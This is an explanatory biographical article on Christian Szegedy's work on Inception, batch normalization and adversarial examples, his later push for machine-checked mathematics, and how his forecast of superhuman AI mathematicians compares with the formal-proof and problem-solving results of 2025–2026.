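# Christian Szegedy: his work on neural networks, machine-checked mathematics and the future of AI

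## Who is Christian Szegedy, and what did he discover at Google?

Christian Szegedy is a mathematician and machine-learning researcher, best known for work on image recognition that he published with colleagues at Google between 2013 and 2015. He has a doctorate in mathematics from the University of Bonn. According to a short biography from the podcast TWIML AI, his early research was on mathematical methods for designing chips whose circuits meet their timing requirements. At Google he moved into computer vision. He co-founded the AI company xAI in 2023, left for the start-up Morph Labs in February 2025, and then worked at Math Inc. In May 2026, the website of a new company, AletheAI, listed him as co-founder and chief executive.

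Szegedy is best known for the Inception network, batch normalization and early work on adversarial examples. The company biography doesn't mention his co-authors, although the Inception paper had nine authors, the first paper on adversarial examples seven, and the batch normalization paper two. The results have lasted, but the explanations that came with them have held up less well, and Szegedy himself has given up two of them.

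### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To classify an image, the network starts with a list of pixel brightnesses. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear step to each sum, commonly replacing negative sums with zero. Without a nonlinear step, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The last layer gives a score for each possible label, such as "husky" or "ostrich", and the network's answer is the label with the highest score.

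A convolution is a layer that needs fewer weights because it reuses them across the image. It slides a filter, which is a small grid of weights, over the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The result is a map of where some pattern occurs, such as an edge or a patch of fur. A layer usually has dozens or hundreds of filters, and each adds one map, or channel, to the output. A block of size 28×28×192 is therefore a 28-by-28 grid with 192 numbers at each position.

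Training sets the network's weights. A loss function measures how wrong the network's scores are on labelled examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands or millions of times. The learning rate sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, because computing the slopes over the whole training set would take too long. The same calculation can give the slope of the loss with respect to each *pixel*, which is how one makes adversarial examples.

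### Inception

By 2014 researchers could dependably improve an image network by making it bigger. But more weights make it easier for a network to memorise its training images, and doubling the filters in two consecutive layers quadruples the computation between them. In *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) set themselves a limit of about 1.5 billion multiply-and-add operations per image and asked how to use them well.

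Their answer was a building block called the Inception module. It applies 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters to the same input in parallel, adds a fourth branch that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and stacks the outputs together. Small filters detect fine detail and large ones detect patterns spread over a wider area, so the next layer can use both.

In this plain form the module is too expensive, and the 5×5 filters are a large part of the trouble. The fix is the 1×1 filter. Such a filter covers a single position, so all it can do is mix the channels there into one number. Sixteen of them turn 192 channels into 16. The first module of the competition network shows how much this saves. Its input is 28×28×192, and its 5×5 branch has 32 filters. Applying these directly would take

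28 × 28 × 32 × 5 × 5 × 192 ≈ 120.4 million multiplications.

Reducing the input to 16 channels first takes 28 × 28 × 16 × 192 ≈ 2.4 million operations, and applying the 5×5 filters then takes 28 × 28 × 32 × 5 × 5 × 16 ≈ 10.0 million. The total is about 12.4 million, roughly a tenth of what the filters would need on the uncompressed input. The whole module takes about 128 million operations, and would take nearly twice as many without compression in this one branch. The risk is that 16 numbers may not keep most of what matters in the original 192.

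The savings made a deeper network possible. GoogLeNet has 22 layers with weights, and the team worried that the gradient would shrink as it passed back through so many. They attached two small extra classifiers to intermediate layers, added their losses to the total with a weight of 0.3, and removed them after training.

GoogLeNet won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest, in which entrants trained on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Its top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label was not among its five best guesses, was 6.67%. The runner-up, VGG, had 7.32%. The 2012 winners, Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues, had an error of 16.4% without outside data, and their network, AlexNet, had 12 times as many weights as GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet reached 6.67% by averaging the predictions of seven trained models over 144 crops of each image. With one model and one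 crop, which took about a thousandth of the computation, the error was 10.07%.

Inception began as a case study by Szegedy of a theoretical result by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues. They had shown that, under strong assumptions, one can build the ideal network layer by layer by grouping units whose outputs tend to rise and fall together. Such a network is sparse, meaning that most possible connections are missing, and computer hardware handles sparse networks badly. Inception was an attempt to approximate it with dense blocks that run fast. Szegedy and his colleagues called it questionable whether the principles behind the design deserved the credit for its success in the contest. They suggested testing this by having an automated system apply the same principles in other domains and seeing whether it finds good networks there too.

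### Batch normalization

Deep networks were still slow and delicate to train. Each layer takes its input from the layers below, which change at every training step, so it has to keep readjusting. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) called this change in a layer's inputs "internal covariate shift". They worried that in networks with an S-shaped nonlinear function, a unit's inputs could drift onto the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is close to zero and learning stalls.

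Their remedy rescales the signal at each unit, using the current batch of examples:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γ·x̂ + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that unit's values over the batch, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the division stable. If a batch of four images gives a unit the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean and variance are both 5, and the rescaled values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training adjusts γ and β like any other weights, so the network can undo the rescaling wherever the original values worked better. After training, fixed averages replace the batch statistics, so the answer for one photograph does not depend on the others in the batch.

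The rescaling has to be part of the network so that the gradient accounts for it. Suppose a layer adds an adjustable constant b, and a separate procedure then subtracts the mean. The subtraction cancels any change to b, so the loss stays the same. If the gradient is computed without the subtraction, training keeps changing b in the same direction, and b grows without limit. Ioffe and Szegedy saw models diverge in early experiments when they computed the normalization outside the gradient step.

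They tested the method on a variant of Inception and counted the training steps each version needed to reach the 72.2% accuracy of the original.

| Version | Steps to 72.2% | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inception alone | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization, nothing else changed | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With further changes and 5 times the learning rate | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
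| With further changes and 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The paper's best-known claim, a 14-fold speed-up, comes from the third row. The "further changes" included dropping one common safeguard against memorisation, weakening another, shuffling the data more thoroughly and distorting the training images less. Batch normalization alone cut the steps by a factor of about 2.3, but its full contribution was probably larger, because the higher learning rate was only usable with normalization. When the original Inception was trained at five times the rate, its weights grew until they overflowed the computer's number format. A combination of six normalized networks reached a top-5 error of 4.82% on ImageNet, lower than the estimated error of human raters.

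Researchers agree that batch normalization speeds up training but disagree about why. Ioffe and Szegedy had supported their explanation by tracking a typical unit in a small digit-reading network, where the inputs drifted less with normalization than without it. That evidence was a correlation, and three years later Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, showed that training could be faster even without the reduced drift. They trained networks with batch normalization and deliberately restored the drift by adding random noise after the normalization layers, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. The layer inputs were then less stable than in an unnormalized network, yet the noisy network trained almost as well as the normalized network without noise and much better than the unnormalized one. The same amount of noise stopped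 the unnormalized network from training entirely.

The mean and variance may be the wrong things to measure, so Santurkar and colleagues tried defining internal covariate shift as how much a layer's gradient changes after the layers below it update, which is closer to the original intuition. By this measure, the normalized networks often had *more* internal covariate shift than the others.

They proposed instead that batch normalization works by smoothing the loss, which can be pictured as terrain with the weights as a position on it. On rough ground, the slope at one point is a poor guide to the ground a few metres ahead, so only short steps are safe. In their measurements, batch normalization made the gradient change far less along its own direction, nearly 100 times less early in training. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the loss and its gradient both vary more gently.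 Other ways of rescaling the signals, which do nothing to keep the distributions stable, worked about as well. The experiments are very strong evidence against the original account, but they used one standard image network on small pictures and some simplified linear networks, so they do not settle what happens in every architecture.

Szegedy seems to agree. In May 2026 he was a guest on The Information Bottleneck podcast, in the episode *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* (2026). The hosts wrote in their summary that the topics include why he "no longer buys the original batch normalization story". The chapter titles mention covariate shift, the loss landscape and whether networks need normalization at all.

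### Adversarial examples

The oldest of the three discoveries is the strangest. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make it give a chosen wrong label. Written as an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

x is the original image, a list of m pixel values between 0 and 1. r is the change made to it, and ‖r‖₂ is the overall size of that change. f is the network's choice of label, and l is the wrong label. The last condition keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so the team used a standard numerical optimiser to minimise the size of the change, multiplied by a constant c, plus the network's loss for the wrong label. They searched for the value of c at which the label flips.

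The search succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich, though the changes were invisible to the eye. On handwritten digits, targeted changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Even with random noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable, about half the answers were still right.

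More troublingly, an image altered to mislead one network often misled others too. To test this, the team split 60,000 training images of digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Changes tailored to a network trained on the first half produced a 5.9% error rate in a network of the same design trained on the second, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the team amplified the changes to size 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. In a network of a different design trained on the *same* half, the amplified changes produced a 98% error rate. The effect therefore transfers only partially between networks, and is considerably weaker when their training data differ.

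This team shares credit for the discovery with Battista Biggio and colleagues, who also published a paper in 2013, on evading machine-learning systems. Later researchers usually cite the two papers together.

As a possible cause, the 2013 paper suggested that adversarial examples might sit in tiny "pockets", so improbable that ordinary test images never land in them, yet scattered so densely that there is one near almost every image. The paper compared them to the rational numbers, which are everywhere on the number line but take up no room on it.

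A year later, Szegedy co-wrote a paper that rejected this guess. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued for a much simpler cause, which is that small effects add up in a weighted sum. A single unit computes w·x, the sum of n inputs multiplied by their weights. If each input changes by a tiny amount ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, every change pushes the sum in the same direction. The sum then grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values. If the weights average 0.01 in size and ε is 0.007, the sum shifts by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically shift it by about 0.03.

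Neural networks are not linear, but their designers keep them close to linear because that makes them easy to train. The same trick should therefore work on them, with the slope of the loss at each pixel standing in for the weight. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, θ the network's weights and y the correct label. The method needs one gradient calculation instead of a long search. The famous demonstration used Szegedy's own GoogLeNet and a photograph of a panda. With ε at 0.007, equal to the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file, the picture still looks like the same panda, but GoogLeNet classifies it as a gibbon. On handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25, which makes the change more visible, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

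This account explains transfer better than the pockets did. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the chosen direction, the network mislabeled it over long unbroken stretches, so the direction matters much more than the exact spot. Two networks that learn roughly similar weights will then share their weak directions. In one test, a simple linear classifier and a deeper network agreed on the same wrong label in 84.6% of the cases where both erred. A classifier built on a very different principle agreed with the deeper network in only 54.3%. They granted that linearity did not account for every shared mistake.

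Their method also made it practical to defend a network by mixing freshly altered images into its training data. This cut the error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network still assigned high confidence to its wrong answers.

The linear account shows how tiny changes can add up, but not why a network would rely on patterns that no human can see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these patterns are useful. They call a feature (any number one can compute from an image) useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if that correlation survives the worst small change an adversary could make. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust, so a network learns both kinds.

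Their best evidence comes from an experiment with deliberately mislabelled pictures. They altered a picture of a dog, for example, imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, choosing the target labels at random, so the labels made no sense to a human. Then they trained a new network on only these altered pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the new network scored 63.3%, compared with about 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harsher version, they always gave each class the label of one particular other class, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the new network still scored 43.7%.

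The invisible changes must carry real information about what cats look like, at least in these datasets, because this result would be hard to explain if they were arithmetic accidents. This may also explain why adversarial examples transfer, since networks trained on similar pictures will find the same fragile cues. The features account fits reasonably well with the linear one. The linear account describes how the changes add up, and the features account describes why the network is sensitive to them. The features account is incomplete, however, since Ilyas and colleagues say that adversarial examples can have other causes. They cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of examples that carry no useful features.

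They may also go too far in describing the fragile features as incomprehensible to humans. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, they guessed correctly at rates well above chance.

Researchers have continued to argue about what causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (August 2025) attributes them to superposition, the idea that networks pack more features into a layer than it has units, so that the features overlap. This idea recalls the less famous half of the 2013 paper, in which Szegedy and his co-authors compared the images that most strongly activate a single unit with those that most strongly activate a random mixture of units. They found the two sets equally meaningful and concluded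 that a network's information lies in the whole space of its activations and that individual units have no special role.

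## Why did he turn to machine-checked mathematics, and what has it produced?

According to TWIML AI, Szegedy has worked on automated reasoning since 2016, a year after the batch normalization paper. He came to see mathematics as the best training ground for general reasoning, because computers can check proofs and mathematics covers everything people can state precisely. But almost all mathematics exists only in prose, which a proof checker can't read.

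### Formal proof and Lean

A formal proof spells out an argument in steps so small that a computer can check each one mechanically. Lean is a language for writing such proofs and a program for checking them. Take this theorem:

*The sum of two even integers is even.*

The ordinary proof is one line. If m = a + a and n = b + b, then m + n = (a + b) + (a + b). In Lean, it looks like this:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
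    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It introduces two integers, m and n, assumes that both are even (`hm` and `hn` are names for those assumptions), and concludes that m + n is even. The rest is the proof. The two `obtain` lines give the names a and b to the halves of m and n. The last line gives a + b as half of the sum and uses `omega`, a built-in procedure, to do the arithmetic.

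Lean users call such procedures tactics. A tactic can be complicated or even faulty without letting a false theorem through, because it only builds a detailed proof, which a small program called the kernel then checks. However, the kernel certifies only the formal statement, and *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this statement may not match what its author meant.

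The example is short because `Even` is already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. Research papers use far more background and skip many steps. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years. The aim of autoformalization is to have an AI do that work.

### DeepMath

Szegedy's first project in the field took on a smaller problem. Automated provers search for a proof by combining known facts, but with tens of thousands of facts to choose from, there are too many combinations to search. The few relevant facts have to be picked out. Szegedy and five co-authors trained neural networks to do this in *DeepMath* (Alemi, Chollet et al., 2016). They listed themselves alphabetically and declared their contributions equal.

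Their networks turned a conjecture and a candidate fact each into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents it), then used the two embeddings to estimate how likely the fact was to help prove the conjecture. Rare symbols were a difficulty, since 60.3% of the words in their library occurred fewer than ten times. The team therefore represented each symbol by the embedding of its definition, which gave the networks information about even the rare ones.

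They tested the method on about 2,700 theorems, all of which automated provers could already prove if given the right facts. An older method, based on hand-designed measures of similarity, led to proofs of 65.1%, and the best pair of networks led to proofs of 67.9%. The gap was wider when the prover could use only the 16 top-ranked facts, with the older method at 24.6% and the networks at 30.5%. One network and the older method together led to proofs of 74.25%, so each led to some proofs that the other missed. Two of the networks also led to proofs of 823 statements that no automated system had proved before.

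The gains were modest, but the team believed this was the first large-scale use of deep learning in theorem proving. They also named two bottlenecks in formal mathematics, weak automated reasoning and the lack of autoformalization, and noted that progress on either would help the other. Szegedy built his later argument on that observation.

### The 2020 argument

Szegedy made the case for machine-checked mathematics in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020), after writing a detailed draft in July 2019. The draft starts from the claim that mathematical reasoning is reasoning about anything that can be specified exactly, such as a theorem, a computer program or a physical model. If so, a machine that could learn to reason in any area of mathematics would be a general reasoner.

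Such a machine needs many problems to learn from. It could generate its own, but nobody knows how to define an "interesting" theorem, and a system left to itself might develop what Szegedy called "alien mathematics" that people could not decipher. Learning from human mathematics is safer, but people have formalized only a tiny part of it, so the machine has to learn to read ordinary mathematical texts.

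The simplest version of the plan is a loop:

1. Translate an informal statement into several candidate formal statements.
2. Try to prove or refute each one.
3. Keep those that turn out to be true and not trivial.
4. Retrain the translator and the prover on the results.
5. Repeat with harder material.

This approach is attractive because the prover gives some feedback on the translations without a person grading every sentence. A bad translation often produces a false statement, which the prover will fail to prove. As the prover improves, it can fill larger gaps in human arguments, and better translation gives it more statements to prove.

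Szegedy called this version naïve and listed ways it could fail. The first translator may be too weak to start the loop. If the filter is too lax, mistranslations that happen to be true enter the training data and make the next translator worse. The prover may waste computation on statements that are impossible to prove, or the system may master one field and never move on to another. Mathematical prose makes all of this harder because it relies on assumptions stated pages earlier or in another book.

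He therefore proposed that the translator should aim only for the neighbourhood of the right statement. Let p be a picture of a page that contains a theorem, and let a(p) be the translator's guess at the embedding of its formal version. A second network computes the embedding e(s) of any formal statement s. A third guides a search outward from theorems already proved, looking for a new one with

e(s) ≈ a(p).

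When the search finds a close, nontrivial match, the pair (p, s) becomes training data. Every s in this search is a proven theorem, so a poor translation can't add a false statement to the library. It can still pair the page with the wrong theorem, and Szegedy warned that loosening the standard for a match was risky.

The loop has held up better than this mechanism. Within two years, Szegedy and his colleagues were using language models to translate text directly into formal statements. He had also recommended proof checkers from the HOL family over Lean, which had no large library at the time, but most of the field has since settled on Lean.

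He expected the benefits to reach well beyond mathematics. Programming also involves turning an informal description into something exact, so a system trained this way might take a request in English and produce a specification, a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Other AI systems could use it as a reasoning component. These benefits depend on his condition that a subject must first be "formalized precisely". That is realistic for computer chips and much of physics, but harder to imagine for history or law, where people often disagree about the premises.

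### Language models as translators

*Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) provided the first strong evidence that machines could do the translating. The researchers showed two language models, Google's PaLM and OpenAI's Codex, a few mathematical statements in English alongside their versions in Isabelle, an older proof checker, then asked the models to translate new statements. Szegedy was the last of the paper's seven authors.

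The models' training data contained very little Isabelle. The largest collection of Isabelle proofs was 180 megabytes, less than 0.18% of Codex's training data, and almost none of it came with matching English text. Codex still translated a problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad perfectly. The task was to prove that no function of a certain kind exists, and Codex restated it as deriving a contradiction from the assumption that one does. The size of the model also mattered. On a school problem about girls lining up in rows, the two smaller versions of PaLM failed and the largest succeeded.

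The team then checked Codex's translations of 150 competition problems by hand and judged 38 (25.3%) perfect. Codex did best in number theory, with 17 out of 50, and worst in intermediate algebra, with 8 out of 50. Most failures came from matching an English phrase to the wrong formal concept or to one that didn't exist, as when Codex made up an Isabelle term for "linear function".

Although the translator was wrong three times out of four, the team used its output to improve an existing neural prover. They had the prover attempt the translated statements, trained it on the proofs it found, and repeated the process. Its success rate on miniF2F, a set of 488 formal competition problems, rose from 29.6% to 35.2%. Even a mistranslated statement can be true, and the prover can learn from a correct proof of it. This was a small working version of Szegedy's loop, although only the prover was retrained,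 not the translator.

### From xAI to AletheAI

Szegedy and Yuhuai Wu, the first author of the 2022 paper, were among the twelve founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Szegedy later moved to Morph Labs as chief scientist. There he argued, according to the summary of a September 2025 TWIML AI interview, *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*, that the informal reasoning of language models is prone to error and subversion, and that formal proof offers a more reliable route to safe AI and a supply of verified training data.

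Math Inc. is a separate company from Morph Labs, but it seems to have grown out of Morph's formalization work, and Szegedy moved with it. Math Inc. started in the late summer of 2025, but its list of milestones begins with a proof from June of that year. TWIML AI lists that proof among the links for Szegedy's interview as Morph's chief scientist. Morph's founder, Jesse Han, presented Math Inc.'s first big result at Harvard and MIT with the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman.

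He now appears to work at AletheAI, judging by the company's website. He co-founded it with Michael R. Douglas, a theoretical physicist who has worked on string theory and machine learning. AletheAI plans to build libraries of formal mathematics, tools for checking scientific software, and readable certificates for long proofs. It also wants to create markets in which AI agents divide up scientific problems.

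### Gauss

The June 2025 proof was of a theorem by the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. The theorem implies that the abc conjecture, a famous claim about equations of the form a + b = c, holds in almost all cases. A system called Trinity produced the proof, which is about 3,500 lines of Lean. Math Inc.'s own system is Gauss, a set of AI agents that write Lean and revise it when the checker rejects it.

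In September 2025, Gauss completed a machine-checked proof of the strong Prime Number Theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number and tightly limits the error. Math Inc. said the proof ran to about 25,000 lines and acknowledged "targeted human scaffolding". Auguste Poiroux, who helped to start the company, described this help in a Lean forum thread, *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (Poiroux, 2025). He said people had written the blueprint, a detailed plan that breaks the proof into small lemmas, although a language model supplied some of the informal proofs. Mathematicians added intermediate steps when Gauss got stuck, and checked the critical statements by hand. Gauss wrote four of the main files from scratch and adapted others from an earlier project led by Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao.

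The work took about three weeks, compared with about 18 months for that earlier project. Jason Rute, a researcher on AI and theorem proving, pointed out in the thread that this was an unfair comparison, since the volunteers on the earlier project were learning Lean as they went.

Other Lean users were impressed by the result but not by the code. One found duplicate lemmas, and another found that Gauss had created none of the general structures that human teams use to organise large projects. Rute counted only about 30 definitions, all basic. Wrenna Robson described the design as "bad to the point of being nearly useless in and of itself", but thought that better training could fix it. These faults matter to anyone who wants to build on the proof or keep it working when Lean changes, but they don't affect whether the theorem is true.

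The next result was much bigger and caused more friction. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal after finding the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions, and with four colleagues she then solved the 24-dimensional case. In 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan, then a student, launched a project to formalize the eight-dimensional proof. According to Math Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*, Gauss took five days to prove everything that was still missing. The human team had expected to need another six months. Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional proof in two weeks, working only from the published paper. By February 2026 the whole project had grown from 70,000 to about 200,000 lines of code.

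Gauss's eight-dimensional result relied on a blueprint and many definitions that Hariharan, Viazovska and their colleagues had already written. The 24-dimensional proof is better evidence of what Gauss could do by itself, though it also came after that groundwork.

Hariharan's team learned of this late. Hariharan told Scientific American, in *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*, that Math Inc. had shared some partial results in the autumn of 2025, and "then the communication stopped". His team had set aside part of the project for an undergraduate thesis. Poiroux replied that the company was small and had focused on improving Gauss, which then unexpectedly produced the complete proof. "In the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences," he said, and promised to be more careful in future. The two groups now work together. Math Inc. has also begun to address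 the code problem by using Gauss to shorten the proof, which peaked at 500,000 lines.

It is hard to say how much of this is Szegedy's work. He had argued for the approach years before the company existed, and a participant in the forum thread recalled a podcast in which he named the Prime Number Theorem as a target. But Poiroux answered the technical questions about Gauss, and the thanks in the sphere-packing announcement name many mathematicians but not Szegedy, who isn't mentioned anywhere in it. The published record supports crediting him with the research direction and the team with the system and its proofs.

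### Autoformalization in late 2026

Math Inc. was soon one of several companies in the field. In February, slides from the Topos Institute (2026) listed it beside Harmonic, Logical Intelligence and Axiom. Asher (2026) records in *Formalize everything, now!* that investors had put $120 million into Harmonic in a single round, and that they put $200 million into Axiom in March. Yet the largest single proof came from Anthropic, a general AI company. In August 2026, an internal version of its Claude model formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and people wrote only the one-line statement.

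| Theorem | Date | System | Time | Lines of Lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong Prime Number Theorem | September 2025 | Gauss | 3 weeks | 25,000 |
| Sphere packing, 8 and 24 dimensions | February 2026 | Gauss | 3 weeks | 200,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | August 2026 | Internal Claude model | 11 days | 13 million |
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem | Autumn 2026 | Claude and ChatGPT subscriptions | 2 days | 414,000 |

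Line counts are a rough guide at best, since wordy code inflates them and they depend on how much background Mathlib already contains. Still, a year earlier Rute had doubted that Math Inc.'s approach could be used to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. When he had asked Kevin Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to formalize part of that proof, how he would feel if the company did it first, Buzzard replied, "I would be elated!"

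By November, Anthropic had cut the time for Fermat's Last Theorem to 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Axiom had formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood, and reported 96 minor errors in 47 of the published papers. Independent experts were satisfied with both companies' work. An earlier formalization of 26 textbooks, which Meta published in May, turned out to be full of mistakes. Mathematicians now also use formal proofs to announce new results. In early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reported that Claude and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had posted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

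The result in the last row of the table may be the most telling, because it needed no special system. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) describes formalizing research papers with ordinary $200 subscriptions. One Claude model acts as manager, maps out the proof and freezes the key statements so that no agent can change them. Up to twelve cheaper models then write the Lean. The cheapest gets about 80% of it right, and stronger ones repair the rest. Armstrong formalized a 145-page paper of his own in about 36 hours.

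Szegedy argued for this capability, but he thought that learning to formalize mathematics would come first and produce a general reasoner. Armstrong's agents are general-purpose models that turn out to be good at formalizing. Formal proofs may have helped to train them, so his idea could still be part of the explanation, but the proofs in the table don't show whether they did.

Formal proofs are still hard to reuse. Asher notes that the Fermat proof is about five times the size of Mathlib, yet it proves much of its background only in the special cases it needs, so the next project can't simply build on it. Different teams keep formalizing the same foundations in incompatible ways. Lichtman has called for a public project to build a single library of all known mathematics, which he estimates would take about 10 billion lines.

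## When did he expect AI to surpass human mathematicians, and was he right?

In 2019 Szegedy expected AI to overtake people at finding proofs by about 2029. He later moved the date up to 2026. The results of 2026 largely support his prediction if the test is solving problems that people have already posed. But AI has not taken over the rest of a mathematician's work, and it succeeded without much of what he thought it would need.

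### What he predicted

The earliest record of Szegedy's prediction comes from Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London. In *The future of mathematics?*, Buzzard (2020) told an audience in Pittsburgh that he had met Szegedy the year before, and that Szegedy had told him that in ten years' time computers "would be better than humans at finding proofs of mathematical theorems". Buzzard himself predicted that over the same ten years computers would help some mathematicians with tedious lemmas at the level of an early PhD student, which proved too cautious. He also expected, correctly, that AI would be poor at mathematics for a while and then suddenly become very good, though he said nobody had a clue when the jump would come.

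The New York Times gave a slightly different version of the 2019 forecast in *A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too* (July 2023), reporting Szegedy's prediction that within a decade a computer would match or exceed the best mathematicians at solving problems. It added that in 2022 he had changed the date to 2026.

*Machine-Learning Mathematical Structures* (2021) gives a third wording of the prediction, that computers "will beat us in finding and proving new theorems by 2030". This is a stronger claim than the other two, because finding a new theorem includes deciding what is worth proving.

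Szegedy also talked about the idea without giving a date. The summary of a podcast interview, *#50 Christian Szegedy* (2021), describes the aim as a system that acts like "a super human mathematician" and understands ordinary language. At the launch of xAI in 2023, he said he had spent seven years trying to create an AI "as good in mathematics as any human". Another speaker, apparently Elon Musk, said AI should not count as human-level until it had solved a fundamental problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis.

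Buzzard was still thinking about the forecast in July 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reported Buzzard's view that language models might eventually become the "supermathematician" that Szegedy had warned of about half a decade earlier. This is weak evidence of what Szegedy said, because the conversation was already seven years old and the 2020 slides record a prediction rather than a warning.

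### The bet with François Chollet

Szegedy also made a bet on the later date with François Chollet, an AI researcher who had worked with him on DeepMath. According to The Information Bottleneck, the bet is that AI will reach "superhuman mathematician level by 2026". The public record doesn't show when they made it, how much they staked, what test would settle it or whether either man has paid.

The main problem with judging the prediction is that it lacks a test, but its deadline is also ambiguous. If "by 2026" meant before the year began, Szegedy was wrong. The best-known AI results of 2025 were solving five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and formalizing theorems that people had already proved. If it meant by the end of 2026, he has a good case, though its strength depends on what "superhuman mathematician" means.

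### Solving famous open problems

In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with AI. Mathematicians had picked questions that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. The Washington Post (2026) reported that four AI systems together solved seven out of ten in a second round in June.

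By then an internal OpenAI model had disproved a famous conjecture. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 the model showed that some arrangements of points have more such pairs than his conjecture allows.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, came in July. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one point into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, then another polynomial map can undo the first, so no two points can end up in the same place.

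Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample found with the company's Fable model. Its map F turns (x, y, z) into a point with these three coordinates:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 at every point, but F has no inverse because it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). This is easy to check by hand. For the second point, for example, the last coordinate of the image is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

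The answer is short, but there are an enormous number of possible formulas. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, thought it "highly unlikely" that Fable had found this one by brute force (The Algorithmic Bridge, *The Month AI Conquered Math*). The mathematician Abhishek Saha said the conjecture was probably the biggest that AI had yet played a significant role in settling (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, 2026).

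Both results were disproofs, so AI might still have been good at finding odd examples but bad at building long arguments. Buzzard told Roytburg that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) described the models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". It counted Claude's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis among the results showing both the abilities and the limits of AI.

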